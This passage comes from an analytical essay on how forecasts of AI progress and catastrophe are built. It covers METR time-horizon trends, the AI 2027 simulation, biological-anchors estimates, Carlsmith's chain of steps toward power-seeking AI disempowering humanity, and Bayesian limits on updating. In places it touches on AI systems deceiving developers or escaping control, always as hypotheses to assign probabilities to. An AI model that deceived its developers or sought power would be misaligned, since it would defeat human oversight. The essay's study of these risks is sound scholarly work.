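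Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their model doesn't assume this growth, since it doesn't use release dates. They do question the unit in which horizons are measured. They see no reason why the roughly straight relationship they found among longer tasks should continue beyond the current maximum of about 30 hours, and a forecast of 167 hours depends on it continuing.

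Many readers also misunderstand the unit, which refers to human working time on a particular set of software tasks. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the main researchers behind the measure, says that people overstate its precision and that it is not the length of time an AI system can work by itself. A horizon of one month would not show that AI can do an arbitrary month of a programmer's work, much less a nurse's.

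### Exponential or S-shaped growth

Exponential growth is a structural assumption too. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it put the doubling time at about seven months and mentioned an S-shaped curve as an alternative, but estimated that any slowdown was far off. By contrast, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to 15 leading systems released up to November 2025, and that curve stops accelerating on June 6, 2025.

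The S-shaped curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose their curve to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Squared error in minutes gives most of the weight to the newest systems, which have the longest horizons. Missing a three-hour horizon by 10% is an error of 18 minutes, while predicting ten minutes for a one-minute horizon is an error of only nine.

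Later measurements have risen above this curve. An S-shaped curve of this kind stops accelerating at half its final height. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, so if the curve fits GPT-5 closely, the curve's ceiling is less than twice GPT-5's horizon. METR's January table lists that horizon as 214 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about seven hours at most. Claude Mythos Preview's measured horizon is more than double that.

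Ge and colleagues also model two technologies that multiply each other's effect. One is the basic language model, and the other is the training in step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced with its o1 system in 2024. Each follows its own S-shaped curve. They prove a result about the product of k such curves whose turning points are evenly spaced over time. At first every curve grows at the same exponential rate, so the product's growth rate is k times that of any one curve. Each time a curve passes its turning point, it stops contributing to growth and the overall rate drops by about 1/k of its original value, until growth stops after the last turning point.

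A steady exponential could therefore be a series of temporary improvements, and it would last only as long as new ones kept arriving. Their fit puts the turning point in November 2024 for basic models and in June 2026 for reasoning. Continued growth then depends on another advance as large as reasoning, and they say that only someone who knows the field can judge whether one will come.

The projection by Ge and colleagues stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Both were already too low by March 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. A seven-month doubling time, starting from about 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, gives less than four hours for that month. This counts against the curves that Ge and colleagues fitted, but not against S-shaped growth in general, because anyone can refit the curve with a higher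 ceiling and a later turning point. Ge and colleagues concede that the data alone can't rule out either shape, and the title of a LessWrong reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, makes the same point.

### Simulating progress: AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. A supporting forecast estimates when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that does an AI researcher's programming 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods extends METR's trend by simulation. Each run starts with a horizon of 15 minutes, measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%, and applies a growth curve until the horizon reaches the level the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, set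 that level at ten years of work, and a colleague set it at a month and a half. The simulation then adds some months for costs to fall and adjusts for AI systems speeding up AI research. Repeating this many times, with most inputs drawn from probability distributions, gives a distribution of arrival dates.

The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to steady doubling and another 40% to growth that is faster than exponential. In the faster version, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Adding up the first n doublings gives

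4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This total never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. The curve goes through infinitely many doublings in less than four years, so it passes every possible target by then. A computational physicist who examined the code in 2025 made this the centre of a long critique. After 45 months, the formula gives no meaningful horizon. Before then, the starting point of AI systems has strangely little effect on the curve. The table shows how many months each version takes without AI speeding up research, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

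| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months of work | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months of work | 206 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years of work | 234 | 45 |

Starting from a time horizon 60 billion times lower delays the superhuman coder by more than 13 years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only 8 to 15 months if each doubling takes less time than the last. A reader of the critique ran the team's full simulation from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. With shrinking doubling times, the measured horizon hardly affects the forecast, which depends mostly on how much less time each doubling takes. Yet the original simulation fixed this reduction at exactly 10% in every run. With a 15-minute starting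 horizon and a ten-year target, the wait is 51 months if the reduction is 5% and 28 months if it is 15%.

The team's main argument for accelerating growth was that someone who can do a one-month task probably needs fewer new skills to do a two-month task than someone going from a one-day task to a two-day task. The critic doubted this because an amateur following tutorials can finish a week-long programming job, but a year-long project needs experience, and AI systems have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from. He also objected that the recent speed-up in METR's data is weak evidence for this particular curve, since countless other curves also grow faster than an exponential.

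The team gave up one argument entirely. They had suggested that growth was even faster than it looked because companies now release models sooner after training them. Shorter delays actually make progress look faster than it is. If earlier models were released seven months after training and newer ones after one month, the release dates are closer together than the underlying advances.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, defended the rest. They agreed that their faster-than-exponential curve was a fairly arbitrary choice, but thought it better to include a plausible effect by judgement than to omit it for lack of data. They called the model the least bad one available. An updated version in June 2025 treated the rate of shrinkage as uncertain and gave median dates for a superhuman coder of 2029 or 2030, depending on the method. It still gave a probability of roughly 25–40%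 for a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland estimated that without any built-in acceleration this probability would be much lower, though still above 10% if one accepts the model's other choices.

The defence is partly fair, because leaving acceleration out is also a structural choice that sets its probability to zero. But when a simulation's most influential input is a guess, running it thousands of times makes the result look more empirical than it is.

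Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Suppose doubling capability more than doubles the gain from the next round. If each round takes at least some minimum time, capability grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. It can become infinite at a fixed date only if the time per round shrinks towards zero. The paper also warns against using METR's time horizon to study such loops, because it can become infinite while other measures of intelligence stay finite. For example, a system that could finish half of the tasks at every length would have an infinite time horizon, but its capability could still be finite.

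### Asking how much computation is enough

Before METR published its trend, the most influential forecasts started from computation. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, estimates when AI will change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods. She then projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement, how cheap computation would become, and how much developers would be willing to spend. The forecast date is when developers would be willing to pay for enough computation to meet the requirement.

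Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra took estimates from biology and gave each a weight.

| Hypothesis about the computation required | Weight |
|---|---|
| What a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized network, with quick feedback on each attempt | 20% |
| The same, with feedback after a moderate time | 30% |
| The same, with feedback after a long time | 15% |
| Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
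| What all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution | 10% |
| More than any of these | 10% |

The hypotheses are very far apart. A growing brain performs about 10²⁴ operations, before Cotra's adjustments for the inefficiency of artificial systems, and evolution performed about 10⁴¹. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used in leading training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Even at that pace, which nobody can sustain for long, going from the first figure to the second would take 24 to 28 years. No experiment in 2020 could determine which hypothesis was closest, so Cotra chose the weights by judgement, and the width of her forecast came largely from those weights.

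Her 2020 forecast had a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she found training with quick feedback more plausible than before, and partly because she was forecasting a less demanding event. By early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, models of this kind had central estimates in the 2030s. Their definitions vary, but the shift toward earlier dates suggests that the 2020 forecast was too late. Nobody can score it directly yet because 2050 hasn't arrived. The report's lasting contribution was to state its hypotheses and weights openly enough that a critic could change one and see the effect.

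Few people outside the modelling teams have done that work. The same review, which RAND published in April 2026, finds that few teams produce such models and that others seldom reproduce them. It lists the lack of independent validation among the field's main weaknesses and calls for the adversarial scrutiny that climate and macroeconomic models receive. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.) Without such scrutiny, agreement between several forecasts may show only that they share a structure.

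### Multiplying a chain of steps

Estimating the probability of catastrophe takes more than a model of AI capabilities, and the most widely used structure for it is a chain of conditions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided one path to catastrophe into six steps, estimated the probability of each assuming all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the six probabilities. He got about 5% by 2070, and later raised his estimate to about 10%.

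*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that the health economist Alex Bates entered in a 2022 contest, applies the same structure to a slightly different event. It takes the invention of AGI as given, drops the 2070 deadline, and adds a step to exclude cases where someone deliberately orders an AI system to do something catastrophic. Bates asked 42 people from communities interested in AI risk for their probabilities.

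| Step, given all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Bates's survey |
|---|---|---|
| People can build sufficiently advanced AI by 2070 | 65% | assumed |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | no such step | 62.5% |
| Some systems get the chance to do great damage | 65% | 85.1% |
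| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 40% | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
| Product | 5.1% | 18.7% |

The multiplication is exact if every conditional probability is right. The usual objection is that people tend to set these probabilities too low. Few people like to say 98%, and many find it hard to fully imagine that all the earlier steps have happened. For example, if AI systems have escaped control and done great damage, human safeguards have already failed, so further failures should look more likely. Small errors in the same direction compound. If each of six probabilities is 10% too low, the product is 47% too low.

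The estimate also depends on which outcome the forecaster divides into steps. If a forecaster lists six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each 80%, the chance of catastrophe is 26%. If another forecaster lists six things that must all go right for humanity to avoid a catastrophe and also gives each 80%, the chance of catastrophe is 74%. For this reason, critics who think there are many routes to disaster, such as the AI researcher Nate Soares, consider Carlsmith's structure biased towards low estimates. A list of required steps also leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips one of them.

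Bates's survey allows a rough check, because respondents also estimated the final probability directly. The direct answers averaged 23.2%, against 18.7% for the product. Among the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Both differences are consistent with the objection, though they are small compared with the disagreements between respondents. They don't show which method is more accurate, since the direct answers could be wrong.

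### Spreading uncertainty over the steps

Bates's headline figure is 1.6%, much lower than 18.7%. He argues that single numbers don't show how unsure people are about each step, and that this uncertainty doesn't cancel out. One very low probability makes the whole product low, and a very high one can't offset it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. Using a method from a 2018 paper on why we see no alien civilisations, he drew one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by multiplying all the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability.

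The step from the spread of results to 1.6% is the weakest part of the argument. Imagine 1,000 houses, half with a 1% chance of burning down this year and half with a 49% chance. An insurer who can't tell them apart should expect 250 fires, so a house picked at random has a 25% chance of burning down. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and premiums based on that would not cover the claims. If Bates's products describe worlds we might be living in, the ordinary average is the right estimate. For his simulation it is 9.65%, six times the headline figure.

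Spreading uncertainty over independent steps doesn't lower the ordinary average, because the average of the products of independent draws equals the product of their averages. The 18.7% is higher than 9.65% because Bates had also combined the survey answers at each step by the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extra weight to answers near 0% or 100%. The same 42 questionnaires give 18.7%, 9.65% or 1.6%, depending on which kind of average one uses at each stage.

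Bates can reasonably reply that many forecasters favour the geometric mean of the odds for combining several people's estimates of a single quantity, and that his data are people's estimates. He also cares less about the 1.6% than about the distribution, since a world with very low risk and a world with very high risk call for different policies. That point still holds if the spread reflects real differences between possible worlds, but the spread may mostly reflect disagreement between 42 people.

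Bates also assumes that the steps are independent, though he calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, suppose an analyst thinks that each step in a two-step chain has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with even odds. Each probability then averages 50%, but the average of the product of the two depends on how they are correlated.

| Relation between the steps | Equally likely products | Average |
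|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 25% |
| Both high or both low | 1%, 81% | 41% |
| One high when the other is low | 9% | 9% |

The answers for each step are the same in every row, but the average varies more than fourfold. For AI, there are good reasons to expect the probabilities of the steps to be high or low together. If researchers remain unable to tell what goes on inside AI systems, for instance, safe systems will be harder to build and dangerous ones harder to stop. Estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones happened doesn't remove this problem, because the analyst can be wrong about both conditional probabilities for the same reason. Drawing each answer from a different respondent makes the problem worse, because it may pair an optimist's view of building safe AI with a pessimist's view of controlling it, even though neither respondent holds both views.

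Bates tested some changes to the model's structure. Merging its six steps into four barely changed the 1.6% estimate, which suggests that the number of steps isn't driving it. But his search of forums where people discuss AI risk turned up only one structure. The eleven usable models he found were Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it that kept the same chain and changed the numbers. All of them in effect assume that only one AI system matters. Bates notes that the chain is badly wrong if containing one dangerous system doesn't mean the next one is contained. If each of 50 systems independently carried a 1.6% risk, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be 55%.

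## What evidence can and cannot correct

Cotra's weights, Davidson's first-trial probability and Bates's chain of steps are all choices made before the next evidence arrives. When critics complain that such choices are arbitrary, Bayesians usually reply that people who start far apart will agree once they have seen enough of the same evidence. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem to this effect in 1962.

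### When shared evidence brings agreement

Suppose Ana and Ben update on the same endless series of observations. The version of the theorem in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* assumes absolute continuity, which here means that Ben gives a positive probability to every event to which Ana gives one. Ana can then be certain that his forecasts will merge with hers, so that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks towards zero. If the condition also holds with their roles reversed, Ben can be certain of this too. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes the condition as agreement on what events are possible.

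Two people can see the same evidence and never come to agree. Suppose Ana is certain that a coin lands heads exactly half the time, and Ben is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Neither rules out any finite run of tosses, so nothing they see can prove either wrong. But Ana gives a probability of 1 to the long-run share of heads being one half, and Ben gives that a probability of 0. They will keep forecasting 50% and 60% for the next toss, however many tosses they see.

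The theorem also doesn't limit how long agreement can take. If two people disagree only about whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100, they will agree in 2101, when the outcome is known. Agreement that late satisfies the theorem but doesn't help anyone decide what to do in 2026.

Two forecasters who share an inadequate list of models can agree on a wrong answer. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the matching result for a single forecaster who averages over a list of models. Her predictions converge on the true probabilities if the true process is on her list, but otherwise she has no such guarantee.

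### Evidence that fits both models

People who meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition can still disagree for a very long time. For example, two forecasters might consider the same two models of AI risk: a high-risk model, under which the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and a low-risk model, under which it is 1%. The worried forecaster gives the high-risk model a weight of 90%, and the calm forecaster gives it 10%. After averaging over the models, the worried forecaster estimates a 45% chance of catastrophe, and the calm forecaster estimates 6%.

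The table shows what happens when both see the same evidence and agree on how strongly it favours the high-risk model.

| Likelihood ratio for the high-risk model | Worried forecaster | Calm forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 45% | 6% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 7% |
| 81 | 49.9% | 45% |
| 1/81 | 6% | 1.1% |

A result that is 1.2 times as likely under the high-risk model barely moves either forecaster. The calm forecaster needs a likelihood ratio of 81 to reach the worried forecaster's starting weights. By then they are within five percentage points of each other, so strong evidence overcomes the prior here. Enough weak evidence can do the same, since 25 independent results with a ratio of 1.2 have a combined ratio of about 95. But safety tests are rarely independent. If 25 laboratories test AI systems that share training methods and data, the later results mostly repeat the earlier ones,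 and their combined ratio could be far below 95.

### Evidence that only wrong models can explain

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that when the true process is missing from a forecaster's list of models, then under fairly general conditions the posterior settles on the model that gives the data the highest average log probability. More data therefore makes the forecaster surer of the best model on the list, even if it fits poorly.

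Suppose an analyst tosses a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 60% of the time. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the likelihood ratio is

(0.6⁵⁰ × 0.4⁵⁰) / (0.3⁵⁰ × 0.7⁵⁰) = (0.24 / 0.21)⁵⁰ ≈ 790

in favour of 60%. If she started with even odds, she is now 99.9% sure of something false. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, her odds are about 10²⁹ to 1. A fair coin on her list would have beaten the 60% coin by about 8 to 1 after the first 100 tosses.

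Checking the fit, as Gelman and Shalizi did with their voting models, would expose the mistake given enough tosses. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives 50 or fewer heads in 100 tosses about 3% of the time, so such a result casts doubt on the 60% figure without ruling it out. In 1,000 tosses, the chance of 500 or fewer heads is below one in a billion.

If two wrong models are equally bad, the posterior may never settle. Suppose the analyst considers 40% and 60% for the same fair coin. Her odds for 60% are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. In 100 tosses, a lead of ten for either heads or tails is ordinary, and it gives odds of about 58 to 1 for one of the models. With more tosses, the leads get longer and keep changing sides, so she will swing indefinitely between near certainty in one model and near certainty in the other. A forecaster whose view of AI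 risk keeps swinging between extremes might also be choosing between two wrong models.

Time horizons provide a more realistic example. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon exceeded the predictions of both METR's original exponential and the curve fitted by Ge and colleagues. An analyst who had considered only those two models would hardly have changed the models' relative weights, because the result was about equally unlikely under each.

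Updating still has some value even when every listed model is wrong. A forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Sterkenburg shows that, over any series of events, the averaged forecast's total score falls short of any listed model's by at most −log w, where w is that model's prior weight. The calm forecaster gives the high-risk model a prior weight of 10%, so their total score can fall at most 3.3 bits below that model's (using base-2 logarithms).

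A total loss of 3.3 bits is negligible over thousands of weather forecasts, but in a single forecast it is a factor of ten in the probability assigned to the outcome. If the catastrophe happens, the calm forecaster's loss relative to the high-risk model is 3.1 bits, because she gave it a probability of 6%, compared with 50% under the model. She can therefore stay within the 3.3-bit limit and still be badly wrong on the one forecast that matters.

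### Hypotheses that nobody listed

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million brings a hypothesis with a prior of one in a million to even odds, but no evidence can raise a prior of zero. A hypothesis usually has a prior of zero because the forecaster hasn't thought of it, not because she has judged it impossible.

*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for the most advanced AI systems, contrasts them with medicines. Regulators often know what can go wrong with a new drug, such as liver damage, and need to find out how probable it is at a given dose. With advanced AI, nobody has yet imagined many of the possible harms. The paper cites the probability theorist Patrick Billingsley for the view that a probability measure requires events someone can articulate, but concedes that others, such as Bruno de Finetti, set up the theory differently.

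The objection applies most directly to estimates built from a list of scenarios, like Carlsmith's chain. A forecaster can give "AI causes human extinction by 2100" a probability directly, without knowing how it would happen. But she can't work out how likely a test result is under a scenario she hasn't described, so she can't update on the result.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of complexity, proposed a method that comes close to listing every possible hypothesis. It considers every pattern that a computer program can generate and gives more weight to shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. On this account, a simple hypothesis is one with a short program, and a preference for simplicity replaces personal judgement about the prior.

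Sterkenburg explains why nobody can carry out Solomonoff's prediction rule, using an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any forecasting rule that a computer can follow, a computer can also generate a sequence of 0s and 1s that the rule never learns to predict. At each step, it picks whichever digit the rule considers no more likely than the other. A rule that learns every computable pattern, as Solomonoff's does, therefore can't be computable, and people can only approximate it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows that different computable approximations don't always converge with one another, so anyone who uses one may lose the guarantee of eventual agreement.

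A preference for simplicity also depends on the programming language the programs are written in. Neth's example is a string that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so zero looks like the better guess for the next digit. In a language where "ten zeros, then ones" is a basic instruction, the second program is shorter, so one looks like the better guess.

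Defenders of the method point to the invariance theorem. A program in one language can run in another through a translator of fixed length, so a hypothesis's length in the two languages can differ by at most the length of a translator. Sterkenburg replies that this guarantee is weak, because nothing limits how long the translator may be. Even a difference of 6.3 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store one typed letter, is enough to produce the factor of 81 between the worried and calm forecasters' prior odds.

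### The argument from non-canonical probabilities

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, uses these points to make a general argument against precise values of P(doom). It calls a probability canonical if it stays about the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid wipes out humanity is canonical, because routine observations of orbits move the estimates from every reasonable framework towards the same narrow range.

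The author argues that AI catastrophe is different because the rival frameworks predict the same history. For illustration, the essay uses two writers on AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will die anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which AGI is an approaching asteroid that its admirers expect to make them immortal. Another year without a catastrophe fits a framework in which disaster is coming as well as one in which it isn't. The likelihood ratio stays near one, and the prior decides the answer. (The essay treats the two men as stand-ins, and notes that Bostrom's paper runs through values of P(doom) from 1% to 99% without defending any of them.)

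The priors favor futures that are simple to describe, and which futures are simple depends on each framework's language. Describing disaster takes a shorter program in a language that has misaligned AI among its basic concepts than in one built around medical risks and working institutions. The essay gives its reasoners unlimited computing power so that nobody can attribute their disagreement to bias or sloppy thinking.

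One natural objection is that a Bayesian averages over many models, so moderate ones should keep her estimate steady. The essay answers with a lower bound. Sort the models into a high-risk group with a chance of catastrophe p and a low-risk group with a chance q, and suppose each framework favours its own group by odds of at least r to 1 after all the evidence. If no other models carry weight, the two estimates of the overall risk differ by at least

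(p − q) × (r − 1) / (r + 1)

With p at 50%, q at 1% and r at 9, the result is 39 percentage points, equal to the gap between the worried forecaster and the calm one. Raising r to 1,000 gives 48.9 points, almost the whole range between the groups.

The bound is correct, but it assumes that changing the language makes one entire group simpler and the other more complex. The author suggests, but doesn't demonstrate, that real frameworks do this. If both forecasters instead give 80% of their weight to moderate models with a 10% chance of catastrophe and split the remaining 20% as before, their estimates are 17% and 9%, a gap of 8 points instead of 39.

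The essay also argues that no simulation of finite length can confirm a permanent loss of humanity's potential, because humanity might still recover after the simulation ends. Any test that a computer can finish will therefore misclassify some futures. This is a real difficulty in defining an event as permanent, but a deadline removes it. Extinction by 2100 either happens or doesn't within a finite time. The same is true of the million-year collapse that Rosenberg and colleagues specified, although nobody will be recording the outcome.

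### Does the likelihood ratio stay near one?

Most of the argument depends on the likelihood ratio staying near one. The essay's appendix defines this as a property an estimation problem may have and proves what follows from it. Whether AI risk has this property depends on which models are in dispute, and the proof does not settle that.

Years without a catastrophe can be very strong evidence against some estimates of catastrophic risk. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, compares a 50% chance of catastrophe in each high-risk year with a 5% chance. Twenty high-risk years without a catastrophe are about 375,000 times as likely if the chance is 5% as if it is 50%.

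The models in the two-forecaster example are much harder to tell apart this way. If each spreads its risk evenly over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, ten quiet years favour the low-risk model by only 1.1 to 1, and all 74 favour it by 2 to 1. The author claims that even a thousand years of safe AI history would not overturn the priors. At the same yearly risks, a thousand quiet years would favour the low-risk model by about 10,000 to 1. The claim holds only for models that put the danger even later or tie it to something that hasn't happened yet. Many people who worry about AI tie the danger to systems more capable than any that exist, and quiet years before such systems arrive provide almost no evidence about what happens afterwards.

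Some writers doubt that years without a catastrophe count as evidence, since nobody would be alive to record a year in which humanity died out. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that this selection effect biases risk estimates from the historical record. If he is right, forecasters can use the calculations above without correcting for it.

Experiments on AI systems offer more than the absence of disaster, but their results may lose most of their force on the way to an estimate of catastrophe. Suppose a set of experiments favours "advanced AI systems commonly deceive their developers" over "they rarely do" by 100 to 1, and that this is their only bearing on the risk. If the high-risk model gives a 60% chance to deception being common and the low-risk model gives 40%, the likelihood ratio between the two models is

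(0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 1.5

Even proof that deception is common could not raise the ratio above 1.5. If the models instead assign probabilities of 90% and 10% to deception, the same experiments yield a ratio of about 8.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a related criticism of P(doom). It argues that although researchers can measure how often AI systems deceive people in the laboratory or how often a safety technique fails, turning such findings into a 15% chance of extinction takes a series of further judgements. The calculation shows how much those judgements matter. It also shows that evidence can settle a dispute only if the rivals expect different answers to a question that someone can investigate before the catastrophe. The essay proposes that they agree in advance on what such an answer would mean.

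One reader of the essay sided with the optimists and argued that everyday facts about algorithms, economics and geopolitics are already enough to overcome any prior. The reader asked how an ideal reasoner could fail to learn the risk after simulating a million civilisations, atom by atom, as they built superintelligence.

The author replied that the amount of data doesn't matter if the data don't discriminate between hypotheses. A model of the world has separable parts, so someone can attach a good or a bad ending to the same accurate account of algorithms and politics, and the likelihood ratio between the two versions is exactly one. Unlimited computing power doesn't help either, because an ideal reasoner still doesn't know which laws govern the world and has to average over all the laws that fit what she has seen.

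This reply is right about models that someone has built to fit the past equally well, but anyone can build such a pair for any question. An engineer could take a perfect account of a bridge and add a prediction that it will collapse next Tuesday, but what we know about steel makes that addition implausible. So the author needs the stronger claim that no knowledge of algorithms or institutions makes one AI outcome more plausible than the other, and people on both sides of the debate offer such knowledge. No real forecaster can run the reader's simulation, though, so at best it shows that the disagreement needn't last forever.

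Unlike the essay's ideal reasoner, real forecasters haven't worked out everything that follows from what they already know. A good argument can therefore change their estimates without any new data, as Einstein's derivation did for Mercury's orbit.

### Evidence that pushes people apart

Finally, the essay argues that the two sides will often disagree about which way a piece of evidence points, unlike in the cases so far. Its example is a new AI model that finds large numbers of zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack software through flaws the software's makers don't know about. Someone using one framework would see this as a sign that AI is outrunning human control and raise their estimate of the risk. Someone using the other would see it as a warning that will prompt governments to act in time, and lower their estimate.

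Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove that shared evidence can drive two perfectly rational Bayesians further apart on a claim. This happens exactly when the evidence's likelihood ratio for the claim is below one for the person who starts with the lower probability and above one for the other person. In their example, two pollsters learn which of the two candidates in each party won the primary.

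| | Pollster A before | Pollster A after | Pollster B before | Pollster B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 (Party X) | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Candidate 2 (Party X) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Candidate 3 (Party Y) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Candidate 4 (Party Y) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Party X wins | 42% | 33% | 58% | 67% |

Pollster A thinks candidate 1 is the weakest in Party X's field, and pollster B thinks the same candidate is the strongest. News that makes candidate 1's nomination more likely therefore lowers A's estimate of Party X's chances and raises B's, and neither has made a mistake. "AI catastrophe", like "Party X wins", covers many different possibilities, so people who weight those possibilities differently can disagree about whether a discovery raises or lowers the total probability.

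The essay models the resulting disagreement as a random walk, in which some pieces of evidence widen the gap between two people's log-odds (the logarithms of their odds) and others narrow it. Suppose the odds start a factor of 81 apart and each piece changes that factor by 1.2. If every piece narrows the gap, agreement takes about 24 pieces. If 40% of them widen it, the expected number is about 120, and if 49% do, it is about 1,200. Above 50%, the two people may never agree. With steps of equal size, the expected number is inversely proportional to the share of narrowing evidence minus the share of widening evidence, although the appendix calls the growth near 50% superexponential.

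Log-odds also exaggerate how much disagreement is left. In the table for the worried and calm forecasters, the odds on the high-risk model stay a factor of 81 apart in every row, yet strong evidence brings their estimates of the risk within five percentage points of each other. People's reading of evidence can also change. The optimist in the zero-day example lowers her estimate because she expects governments to respond. If two years pass without a response, that reason is gone, and she and the pessimist should both treat the episode as bad news. People can stay polarised permanently despite unlimited shared evidence only if Blackwell and Dubins's condition fails, for instance because each side gives zero probability to the other's main account of how things will go, which few people do when asked for a number.

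### Expecting to become more worried

Bayesian theory also requires a forecaster's probability today to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Carlsmith has applied this requirement to AI risk, partly to explain what went wrong with his own estimate.

In one of his examples, a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a coming AI system will be alarmingly smart. If it is, she will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. She will probably become more worried later, which is consistent with that estimate because an 80% chance of rising 8 points balances a 20% chance of falling 32. But if she says 10% today and expects to say 50% when she sees such a system, her estimates are inconsistent. She should either have raised her estimate already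 or explain why her later reaction will be wrong.

People should give at most a 1-in-x chance to their own probability ever growing x-fold. The median sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues began at 0.1%, so that person should have given at most a 1% chance to ever reaching 10%. If someone starts that low but can easily imagine an experiment or a product launch that would take them to 10%, their starting probability is too low by their own standards.

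Carlsmith found this problem in his own report. He had put the probability of sufficiently advanced AI at 65% and the probability of catastrophe at 5%, which implies a risk of about 8% once such systems exist. When he imagined facing machines that outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, so he raised his estimate.

Some sceptics can reasonably expect their worry to rise before it falls. Carlsmith gives an example that he credits to Katja Grace. People in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so a mile downstream. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%, though they will still expect to survive. Someone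 who thinks AGI is likely and probably safe is in a similar position. But this rise is small, and a jump to 50% at the same point would show that something was wrong with the earlier numbers.

None of this determines which estimate is right. A sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned forecaster at 25% both pass the test if each expects their estimate, on average, to stay the same, and anyone who expects no informative evidence passes automatically. The rule also doesn't determine whether to correct today's estimate or the imagined later one. People who fear flying know that their estimate of the chance of a crash will jump when they board, but they shouldn't raise it now. On AI, Carlsmith trusts his future self more than his present one because his future self will have seen more, but he admits this is a judgement call.

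The average also covers only the futures the forecaster has thought of. When she meets an argument or a danger she had not considered, her earlier expectations about her own updates may be worthless, and a large jump can be the right response. In that case, Carlsmith advises admitting the mistake and moving to the better number, even if the old estimate implied that such a move was very unlikely.

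## Checking estimates against outcomes and against each other

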